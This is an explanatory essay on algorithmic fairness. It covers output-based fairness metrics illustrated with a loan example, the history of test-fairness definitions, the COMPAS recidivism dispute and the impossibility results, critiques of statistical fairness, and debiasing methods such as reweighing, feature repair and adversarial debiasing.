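# Correcting Algorithmic Bias Through Outputs Rather Than Model Internals, and the Limits of This Approach

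## What does it mean to debias an algorithm by its outputs?

Algorithmic bias is a tendency of a computer system to treat people unjustly, or to work less well for them, along lines of race, gender or some other attribute. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives a similarly broad definition in her entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. She adds that researchers mostly study bias in the model itself, although people use the term for what goes wrong at any stage, from framing a problem to using the finished system. Many of these systems help distribute benefits and burdens. Banks use them to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and courts to judge whether a defendant can safely be released before trial.

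To debias such a system is to change it so that its bias shrinks or disappears, which requires a way to measure the bias. Most researchers in the field, known as fair machine learning, measure it in the system's outputs, meaning the scores or decisions it gives for individual people. They compare the outputs across groups, count the errors in each group, and then alter the data, the training or the cut-off for a favourable decision until the chosen figures match. Some of these changes affect the model's internals, since retraining changes its weights, but the correction is still judged by whether the figures match, regardless of how the model produces them.

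### From a lender's purpose to a borrower's life

Suppose a bank wants software to decide on loan applications. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) trace such cases back to the institution's purpose, which is set well before any computing starts and for a bank may simply be profit. Anyone who objects to that purpose will also object to a model that serves it well, even if its results are equal across groups.

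"Profit" is too vague for an algorithm to learn, so the designers choose a target variable, the quantity the model is to predict. Here it is whether an applicant will repay. This choice already leaves out a lot. For example, wrongly refusing a loan for a degree now counts the same as wrongly refusing a loan of the same size for a holiday home. In other fields the target is a proxy for something that can't be measured directly, and it may be a worse proxy for one group than for another. Suresh and Guttag (2019) call this measurement bias, one of six sources of harm they distinguish in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. In one of their examples, doctors are more likely to miss or misdiagnose a woman's condition when self-reported pain is a symptom, so a diagnosis is a biased proxy for having the illness.

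The bank then assembles training data from its past loans. Each row holds a borrower's features, such as income, credit history and postcode, and the recorded outcome of whether the borrower repaid. Applicants whom the bank refused are systematically missing, because they never had a loan to repay and nobody knows whether they would have repaid one. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. The existing rows can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues point out that immigrant communities have historically done more of their lending informally, so a credit file that counts only bank loans understates their record of repayment. A group may also have too few rows for a model to learn much about it, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Even complete and accurate data can reflect past injustice, for example if one group repaid less often because employers had long paid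 it less. This is called historical bias, and better measurement does not remove it.

Next, a learning algorithm searches for the rule that best predicts repayment in those rows. This rule is the model, and its internals are the weights, features and intermediate quantities that turn an applicant's details into a score. Even with good data, a single rule can fail people for whom the same feature means something different. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, appear to vary in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so one model of diabetic complications may not work especially well for anyone. Withholding group membership from the model doesn't help much either. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call that idea ineffective because of "redundant encodings", ways of predicting the protected attribute from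 the remaining features. A postcode is the usual example of such a proxy.

Developers test the model on data held back from training, but if that data includes few people from a particular group, the test can hide the model's bias against them. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face datasets, so a commercial face-analysis product could do badly on them with little effect on its overall score.

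For each new applicant, the finished model produces a score, say 0.72, which estimates the probability that she will repay. The bank sets a threshold and approves everyone at or above it. The threshold depends on how much a default costs the bank compared with how much a good loan earns. A loan officer may interpret the score before the bank decides, possibly in ways the model's makers did not foresee. Approval does not always help the applicant. Mitchell and colleagues note that a loan she cannot repay could damage her credit score.

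The right remedy for bias depends on where the bias entered. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague is building a model to rate job candidates, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and he sees it marking women down. He gathers many more records of women, but nothing changes. The smile detector had lacked data, whereas the hiring model had plenty of data but was trained on skewed human ratings, and the added ratings came from the same source and had the same skew.

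### Three things called "outcome"

Writers on fairness use the word "outcome" for three different things. It can mean the model's output, as when an applicant complains about the outcome of her application. It can mean the recorded outcome, such as the repayment or default that later appears in the bank's files. And it can mean what happens to the person. A man might get a loan and repay every instalment on time, but only by selling the van he needed for work. The model's output was favourable and his recorded outcome is perfect, but he is worse off than before.

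In the literature, the phrase "outcome fairness" mainly uses the first sense. It refers to fairness judged by comparing outputs, and the errors in them, across groups. An error is a mismatch between an output and a recorded outcome, so the second sense supplies the standard for judging outputs. The third sense plays no part, so a bank can report excellent outcome fairness without knowing how any of its borrowers fared.

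### Measuring the difference between two groups

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a bank for loans. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 400 would, so the groups' base rates of repayment are 60% and 40%. The model sorts the applicants as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 520 | 280 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 120 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 60 |
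| Would default, refused | 320 | 540 |

No real bank could fill in the second and fourth rows, because of selective labels. The example simply stipulates them.

The model looks almost equally accurate for both groups, with correct predictions for 840 people in group A and 820 in group B. Researchers measure fairness by breaking these totals down into separate rates, each calculated over a different set of people.

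| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approved, out of all applicants | 600/1,000 = 60% | 340/1,000 = 34% |
| Equal opportunity | Approved, out of those who would repay (true positive rate) | 520/600 = 87% | 280/400 = 70% |
| Equalised odds | The true positive rate, and also approved out of those who would default (false positive rate) | 87%, and 80/400 = 20% | 70%, and 60/600 = 10% |
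| Predictive parity | Would repay, out of those approved | 520/600 = 87% | 280/340 = 82% |

Let D = 1 stand for approval, Y = 1 for repayment and G for the group. Demographic parity requires P(D = 1 | G), the probability of approval given the group, to be the same for A and B. It fails here by a wide margin. Because demographic parity does not depend on repayment, a bank could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

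Equal opportunity asks that P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) be the same. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the measure, put it in terms of loans: people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one. In the example, a creditworthy applicant from group A runs a 13% risk of refusal, and one from group B a 30% risk. Equalised odds adds the same demand for Y = 0, the people who would default. A false positive in lending is a loan that goes bad, and future defaulters in group A get such loans at twice the rate of those in group B. (In criminal justice the "positive" prediction is usually the harmful one, high risk, and a false positive may then be a person kept in jail without need.)

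Predictive parity reverses the conditioning and requires P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) to be the same for each group, so that approvals are correct equally often. On this measure the gap is only about four points. Group A's score equals its true positive rate, 87%, only because the group has 600 repayers and 600 approved applicants. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds.

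The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by the number who actually lack it. Both Hardt and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues define it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry instead divides by the number of people predicted to have the trait, which gives what statisticians call the false discovery rate. In the lending example, group A has the higher false positive rate (20%, against 10% in group B) but the lower false discovery rate (13%, or 80 of 600 approvals, against 18%, or 60 of 340). Because the false discovery rate is the share of approvals that turn out wrong, equalising it gives predictive parity, which the entry contrasts with equalised odds.

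All these figures describe yes-or-no decisions, whereas calibration within groups is a property of the scores behind them. It requires that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% go on to repay, and likewise for every other score. A calibrated model can still fail predictive parity. If most of group A's approved applicants score far above the threshold and most of group B's score just over it, a larger share of A's approved applicants will repay, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups. The 87% and 82% in the example could have come about in this way.

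The measures also differ in what a bank needs to know to compute them. It can compute approval rates from its decisions alone. Predictive parity requires the repayment records of approved borrowers, which the bank will have in time. True and false positive rates also depend on whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so in practice the bank has to estimate this or assume that the refused resemble the accepted. There are other measures, many of them closely related to these, and a survey by the philosopher Brian Hedden, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers eleven.

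### Changing the outputs, the internals or the target

Eight counts, four for each group, are enough to calculate everything in the second table. The calculation doesn't use the applicants' incomes, credit histories or postcodes. Hardt and colleagues call tests of this kind "oblivious" because the result depends only on the group, the recorded outcome and the output, not on which features the model uses or what form it takes.

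A bank that corrects by outputs works towards those figures. It might leave the model unchanged and lower the score cutoff for group B until 87% of that group's applicants who would repay get loans, or it might retrain the model with equal rates as a condition. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, acknowledges that such methods reduce disparities but objects that they check only what a model predicts, not how it reaches the prediction.

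Engineers at a bank that corrects its model's internals might find that living in certain postcodes lowers an applicant's score mainly because the postcode indicates her group, and try to remove that influence. The standard they apply is procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made, including which features count and how much. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it as a requirement to evaluate individuals on consistent, non-discriminatory criteria. Approval rates of 60% and 34% might then move closer together, move further apart, or hardly change. Models can also meet an output standard without being procedurally fair. In experiments on four datasets, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) found models that met similar output constraints but differed markedly in their explanations, that is, in estimates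 of how much each feature contributed to a decision.

The bank could also leave both alone and change what the model predicts. The engineer with the hiring model would do this if he replaced human ratings with a better measure of whether candidates can do the job. So far, the bank's model has predicted repayment on the bank's present terms. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a choice between granting and denying a loan leaves out other options, such as longer loans at lower interest. If the bank had records of such loans, it could train a model to predict who would repay one. Some people listed as defaulters in the first table would then count as repayers. The base rates of 60% and 40% would shift, and so would the true and false positive rates, without anyone adjusting a threshold or a weight.

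## Why does most research judge fairness by outputs?

Most research judges fairness by outputs partly because an outsider checking a model, such as a bank's, can usually obtain some of its decisions and little else. But limited access can't be the whole explanation, because statisticians were comparing results across groups half a century ago, when they were testing paper exams and could read every question.

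### Fair exams, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that take federal money. People soon asked whether the tests these institutions used to select applicants broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes the decade of research that followed, in which testing specialists tried to define a fair test mathematically.

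T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, published the first definition in 1966. She called a test biased if it consistently predicted worse or better results for members of a group than they went on to achieve. Suppose students who score 500 on an entrance exam later average a college grade of 2.6, but Black students with that score average 2.9. A college that relied on the overall figure would underestimate its Black applicants. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, the main US college entrance exam, with later grades at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they got.

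Other researchers objected that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still produce different error rates in groups with different base rates. Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how a test is used, not on the test itself. By his definition, the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. In the lending example, the bank approves 600 people in group A, where 600 would repay, and 340 in group B, where 400 would, so Thorndike's ratio is 1 for A and 0.85 for B. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, the measure that Hardt and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2016 as equal opportunity. Robert Linn described predictive parity the same year as Cole's proposal. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added equalised odds in 1976, but rejected it because they mistakenly believed that it can hold only when base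 rates are equal.

By then Richard Darlington had proved that some of the definitions exclude one another. He expressed them in terms of the correlations between group and test score, group and later performance, and test score and later performance. Suppose group and performance correlate at 0.2, and score and performance at 0.5. Cleary's definition then requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score (0.2 divided by 0.5), and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, close to equalised odds, requires 0.1 (0.2 multiplied by 0.5), and a fourth, close to demographic parity, requires zero. A test has only one correlation between group and score, so in this example it can satisfy at most one of the four definitions. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly, or if group and performance are uncorrelated.

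Research on these definitions stopped soon after March 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to them. Cole wrote in 2001 that the research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair. Linn had already suggested a reason in 1976, which was that each formula has values built into it that researchers would have to debate openly. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the work had become disconnected from the practical needs of politics and the law. Meanwhile, employers had begun to adjust results directly. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked each job applicant only against people of the same ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming, until Congress banned it in 1991.

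Test designers did keep one method that looks inside the exam, called differential item functioning. It compares how often people of equal ability from different groups answer a particular question correctly. If the rates differ, the designers look for the cause and may drop the question. In practice they usually measure ability by the score on the exam itself, so the method can't detect a bias that all the questions share. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent in machine learning in 2018. They suggested one for lending, which would compare the incomes of applicants from different groups who have the same predicted chance of repaying.

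### The COMPAS dispute

Machine learning researchers took up the old definitions, mostly without knowing it, and the controversy over COMPAS did more than any other to spread them. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool sold by the company Northpointe that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Courts in several US states use these scores in decisions about bail and sentencing.

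*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, begins with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter from the street with a friend. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had stolen $86.35 worth of tools from a shop and had earlier served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden at high risk of reoffending and Prater at low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

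Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports an error rate of about 4% in a random sample of 400 matches. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The counts for the Black and white defendants with two full years of records were as follows.

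| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

A "positive" here is a higher-risk rating.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, out of those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
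| Rated low risk, out of those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| New arrest, out of those rated higher risk | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

The reporters based their charge of bias on the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. A regression that controlled for prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

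In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe said it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its case rested largely on predictive parity (the third row). A higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists outside the company, also defended the tool. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* reanalysed the data that the reporters had made public. Of those rated low risk, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% for those rated medium risk, and 73% and 75% for those rated high risk. The scores therefore meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Following the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, the criminologists checked whether the line relating scores to later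 arrests differed by race, a method that closely resembles Cleary's. They also feared that the article would turn policymakers against risk tools at a time when these tools might make the courts less biased than judges are on their own.

Some of their other objections were weaker. Flores and colleagues criticized the reporters for combining medium and high scores, but the gap grew when ProPublica counted only high scores as positive. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating. The criminologists also pointed out that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That criticism applies as much to Broward County, which was using the scales before trial, as to the reporters.

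Both sides calculated correctly. The reporters grouped people by what happened later and checked how COMPAS had rated them, while the company grouped them by rating and checked what happened later. The choice has practical consequences. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a simple policy in which everyone rated higher risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. The average difference in penalty between two groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum, multiplied by the gap in the groups' rates of higher-risk labels. If the maximum were 12 months longer than the minimum, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts, even though the label would be about equally reliable for both groups.

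### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

Chouldechova then showed, in a proof of a few lines, that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data were rearrested.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them are actual positives. The model correctly marks TPR × pN of these positive, where TPR is the true positive rate. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of the model's positive decisions that are right. For every correct positive decision there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which makes the number of false positives TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of actual negatives, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

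FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This holds for any yes-or-no decision rule that makes at least one correct positive decision, regardless of how the rule works internally. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are the same for both, so any difference in p makes their false positive rates differ. The only exception is when PPV is 100%, which means there are no false positives.

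Suppose the bank improves its model for group B until PPV and TPR are both 87%, the same as for group A. The last two factors then multiply to 0.133 in both groups. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the false positive rate is 20%. In group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so the false positive rate is 9%. Future defaulters in group A would get loans more than twice as often as those in group B, even though approvals were equally reliable and creditworthy applicants were equally likely to be approved in both groups.

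With the COMPAS base rates, equal PPV and equal TPR would still leave the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%) than white reoffenders (52%). Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal, but the tool would have had to identify white reoffenders at 1.6 times the rate of Black reoffenders, making the false negative rates unequal.

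In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, actual positives have the same average score in each group, and so do actual negatives. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

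In the lending example, let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default, and suppose both are the same for groups A and B. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. This gives 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 for group A and 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4 for group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so everyone who would repay must score 100% and everyone who would default must score 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help the bank distinguish between applicants.

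Darlington had found the same two exceptions in 1971. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can be approximately met only when one of the exceptions approximately holds, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't remove the conflict. Their theorem also applies to scores that people assign by judgement. It doesn't settle which condition matters most, and philosophers still disagree about that.

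The theorems gave a precise problem to researchers, who responded by developing more measures and methods for trading one against another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prominence of the COMPAS dispute led many to assume that some mathematical formula must be important to fairness, even though they disagreed about which one. Ben Green and Lily Hu rejected this assumption in 2018, arguing that calling an incompatibility between statistics an impossibility of fairness confuses the measures with fairness itself. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of such criticisms, traces the statistical definitions from the dispute into free software kits from IBM and other large companies.

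### What can be learned from outside

Neither side in the dispute based its argument on the formula itself. Northpointe gave ProPublica a general description of it, which mentioned factors such as education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. Angwin and colleagues pointed out that defendants and the public therefore could not see what was driving the disparity. ProPublica could still measure the disparity, because that required only scores, races and later arrests.

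Software engineers similarly look for faults by running a program. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of this approach, uses the term "fairness bugs" for mismatches between the fairness someone requires of a system and what it does. An ordinary test checks the output for a single input, but fairness is harder to test, partly because different definitions call for different checks.

Access to the formula would not always have helped. In a simple scoring formula, anyone can read how many points a prior conviction adds, but a large neural network has millions of weights or more, and few mean anything on their own. Even in a small model, two features may carry much the same information, as income and postcode often do. The learning algorithm can then divide the weight between them in many ways that give nearly identical predictions, so a small weight on postcode doesn't show that location is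 unimportant.

The obvious way to correct a model's internals is to remove race or sex from its inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". This fails when other inputs, such as postcodes, act as proxies. Suppose 90% of group A live in the north of a city and 90% of group B in the south. A bank that lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south approves 90% of A and 10% of B without recording anyone's group. COMPAS does not ask about race, but it asks whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, told Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

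Ignoring a person's group can also cause errors that considering it would correct. In Broward County, ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48% of women with the same rating. A judge who took the rating at face value would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version of the tool for women, which the county did not use. A tool that took account of sex would probably have been fairer to women. Nobody could have noticed the problem without recording defendants' sex and comparing results.

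Another advantage of comparing outputs is that they are what affect people, whatever weights produced them. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, had a plea deal for a year in county jail. The judge looked at his COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and sentenced him to two years in state prison instead.

People who distrust the developer, or one another, can also check outputs for themselves. Flores and colleagues, Chouldechova, and the reporters all worked from the same Broward County records, and none had to rely on Northpointe's account of its product. They almost entirely agreed on the figures but disagreed about how to interpret them. However, the records show arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crimes.

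### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

These practical reasons explain why investigators test outputs, but they don't fully explain why a whole movement came to see comparisons between groups as the central question about algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and former insider who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, offers an explanation in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He describes a coalition of academics, civil rights groups, journalists and others who believed that technology should serve justice as well as profit. Each had its own reason to express that belief in terms of fairness between groups.

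Judging fairness by outputs gave computer scientists and statisticians a well-defined mathematical problem. It gave legal scholars new questions under established discrimination law, and that law gave companies a reason to pay attention. Journalists got stories that readers grasped at once. Scholars argued at length about whether unequal error rates matter, but the public needed no explanation of the COMPAS disparity. Civil rights groups could draw new attention to old inequalities, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions.

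Judging fairness by outputs also let people and businesses pursue contested political aims as if they were technical repairs. Weinberg, drawing on the historian Rodrigo Ochigame, recounts that when civil rights and feminist campaigners objected to pricing by risk group, US insurers presented fairness as a complex technical matter of accurate prediction. This shifted the argument away from whether insurers should sort people by risk at all. Makers of hiring software now advertise that their products have passed bias audits.

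Narayanan thinks the movement has prevented little harm, which he attributes to confusion about what "fair" describes. An algorithm's statistical fairness is only loosely related to what happens to people. Studying the algorithm alone cannot show whether the whole decision process is fair, because that process also includes the officials, the appeals and the institution's aims. He calls it a category error to treat statistical fairness as proof that the whole process is fair.

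Andrew Selbst and colleagues had described a similar mistake in 2019 as the "framing trap", in which researchers draw the boundary of the problem around the algorithm and leave out the people and institutions that act on its results. In Kentucky, for example, the use of risk scores for bail benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more racially biased than the judges. A test of the scores alone could not have revealed this difference between judges.

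He also asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a forecast they could barely challenge. Legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied when such detention is justified by asking people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of various crimes. They concluded from the answers that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. If they are right, detaining people based on COMPAS scores would have been unacceptable even if the error rates had been equal.

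The argument is persuasive about what comparisons between groups leave out, but it is less damaging to output testing, as some of Narayanan's own examples show. Reporters who tested Retorio, a tool that rates job applicants from video, found that it gave much higher scores to the same recording after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. They learned this from the tool's outputs, without comparing any groups. Another investigation did compare groups, and found that in 2016 white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery, although Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan accepts that such comparisons are useful as a diagnostic, a sign that something in the wider system may be discriminatory, but he opposes requiring a system to make the figures equal.

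He also credits the movement with some fixes. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program after finding it was biased by gender, and Facebook changed how it targets certain advertisements. In his view, these changes came about only through public scrutiny and legal action or the threat of it.

Who carries out the tests therefore matters. *Beyond Debiasing*, a report by Balayn and Gürses for the campaign network European Digital Rights, criticises European Union policy papers for relying on technical debiasing, which lets the companies that supply AI systems decide what counts as discrimination and when they have dealt with it. The report urges policymakers to put more weight on audits and ensure that auditors can work independently. ProPublica could do so because Florida law required a sheriff's office to release its records. Hiring software is much harder to examine. Narayanan knows of no vendor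 that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance.

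## How do the standard methods change a model's decisions?

Researchers divide the standard corrections into three families. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training process, and post-processing changes how a finished model's scores become decisions. The lending example can illustrate all three. The bank's model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 34% in group B. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 87% in A and 70% in B.

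### Before training: changing the data

The simplest correction changes only how much each past borrower counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it reweighing. Suppose the bank's training data looks like the 2,000 applicants in the example. Half of them belong to group B and half repay, so if group and repayment were unrelated, B's repayers would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the data. They actually make up 20%. Reweighing gives each record the ratio of the expected share to the actual share:

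weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The label is the recorded outcome, here repayment or default. B's repayers and A's defaulters each make up 20% of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. A's repayers and B's defaulters each make up 30% and get a weight of 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. Each of the four sets now counts as 500 people, so the weighted groups have the same base rate. The learning algorithm then searches for the rule with the smallest weighted error. Refusing a creditworthy applicant from B adds 1.5 times as much to that error as refusing one from A.

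Kamiran and Calders also describe a blunter technique, "massaging", which changes the labels. An algorithm ranks the borrowers by their estimated chance of repaying. It then relabels the most promising defaulters in group B as repayers, and the least promising repayers in group A as defaulters, until the base rates match. In the lending example, this takes 100 changes in each group, so 200 of the 2,000 labels become false.

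Kamiran and Calders proved that, even without massaging, a model that predicted every label correctly would have to start making mistakes to equalise its approval rates. In the lending example, it would make at least 200. But if the labels came from prejudiced decisions, as they might in hiring, a model that disagrees with them may be right.

The researchers tested their techniques on US census records of 48,842 people, using them to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree trained on the unaltered data predicted high earnings more often for men than for women, with a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Removing sex from the data left a gap of 16.7 points. Preferential sampling, which uses the same ratios as reweighing but duplicates or deletes borderline records instead of weighting them, was more effective than reweighing. It cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell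 from 86.1% to 84.3%.

None of these techniques guarantees equal outputs, because the model still learns from features that differ between the groups. If the bank's features predicted repayment perfectly, the most accurate rule would make no errors however the training examples were weighted, and it would still approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, therefore alter the features and leave the labels as they are. They aim to make it impossible to predict a person's group from the remaining data. One way to do this is to adjust values by rank. If the median income is $40,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B, the bank might record both as $35,000, and average the two groups' incomes in the same way at every other rank. Each applicant keeps her rank within her group, but her recorded income no longer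 indicates her group. Even after each feature is repaired separately, combinations of features can still indicate it.

Feldman and colleagues check a repair using a link between how accurately someone's group can be guessed and the "80% rule" in US employment guidance. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate suggests disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral process has results that differ widely between groups. The bank approves 34% of B and 60% of A, a ratio of 57%. Guessing from these decisions that everyone approved is in A and everyone refused is in B would be wrong for 40% of A and 34% of B, an average of 37%.

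Feldman and colleagues proved that, when 34% of B are approved, a decision rule breaks the 80% rule only if this average error is about 46% or lower. If no algorithm can guess people's groups that well from the repaired features, then no model trained on those features can break the rule at that approval rate. The check is therefore only as reliable as the best algorithm available for guessing groups. It also weakens as B's approval rate falls, because the error threshold rises toward 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

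### During training: putting a price on the gap

In-processing methods build the fairness measure into training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method in which engineers set a limit on the gap between groups, and an algorithm then searches for the most accurate model within that limit.

Their method replaces the limit with penalties and rewards for approvals. Suppose the engineers want equal approval rates, and the model currently approves too few people from B. A wrong decision loses 1 point. Approving anyone from A now loses an extra 0.2 points, and approving anyone from B gains 0.2. For a creditworthy applicant from B, refusal loses 1 point and approval gains 0.2, a difference of 1.2 points. For a creditworthy applicant from A, refusal loses 1 point and approval loses 0.2, a difference of 0.8. An ordinary learning algorithm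 can use these differences as weights on the records, as in reweighing. If the extra penalty rose above 1 point, refusing a creditworthy applicant from A would lose fewer points than approving her, which amounts to changing her label, as in massaging.

Unlike reweighing, which fixes the weights once, this method keeps adjusting them. After each round of training, the software measures the model's outputs, raises the price of whichever limits the model exceeds, and trains again. Mathematically, this is a game between two players with opposite interests in the quantity

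L = error rate + Σ price × (gap − limit)

where the sum covers all the limits. One player chooses the model to make L small, and the other chooses the prices to make it large. Training stops when neither player could improve its position by more than a small preset amount.

This produces one model per round, and the software picks one at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues accept this because randomising allows a better balance between accuracy and equality. A simpler variant, grid search, tries a list of penalties and keeps the best model. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-correction methods, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the limit the engineers set. The method compares each group with the overall rate, so with a limit of 5 points, A could be 5 points above that rate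 and B 5 points below it.

The method works for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It can't enforce predictive parity or calibration, because both are rates among people who received a particular decision or score, and changing the model changes who those people are.

Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed formula for the gap with a second model. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a "predictor" to estimate, say, repayment, and an "adversary" to guess each person's group from the predictor's score. If A's scores tend to be higher than B's, the adversary will often guess correctly. At each step, the training improves the adversary's guesses and also subtracts a multiple of the following from the predictor's weights:

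∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's error, L_A is the adversary's error, and ∇ gives the direction of change in the predictor's weights that would increase a given error fastest. The first term makes the predictor more accurate. The second cancels any part of that change that would help the adversary, and the third makes the adversary's task harder, to a degree that the engineers set with α.

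If even a strong adversary can't predict people's group any better with the scores than without them, the scores carry no information about group, and the predictor satisfies demographic parity. For equalised odds, the engineers also give the adversary the recorded outcome, so the scores improve its predictions only if they differ between groups in ways the outcome doesn't explain. For equal opportunity, the engineers train the adversary only on people with the favourable outcome, such as those who repaid a loan.

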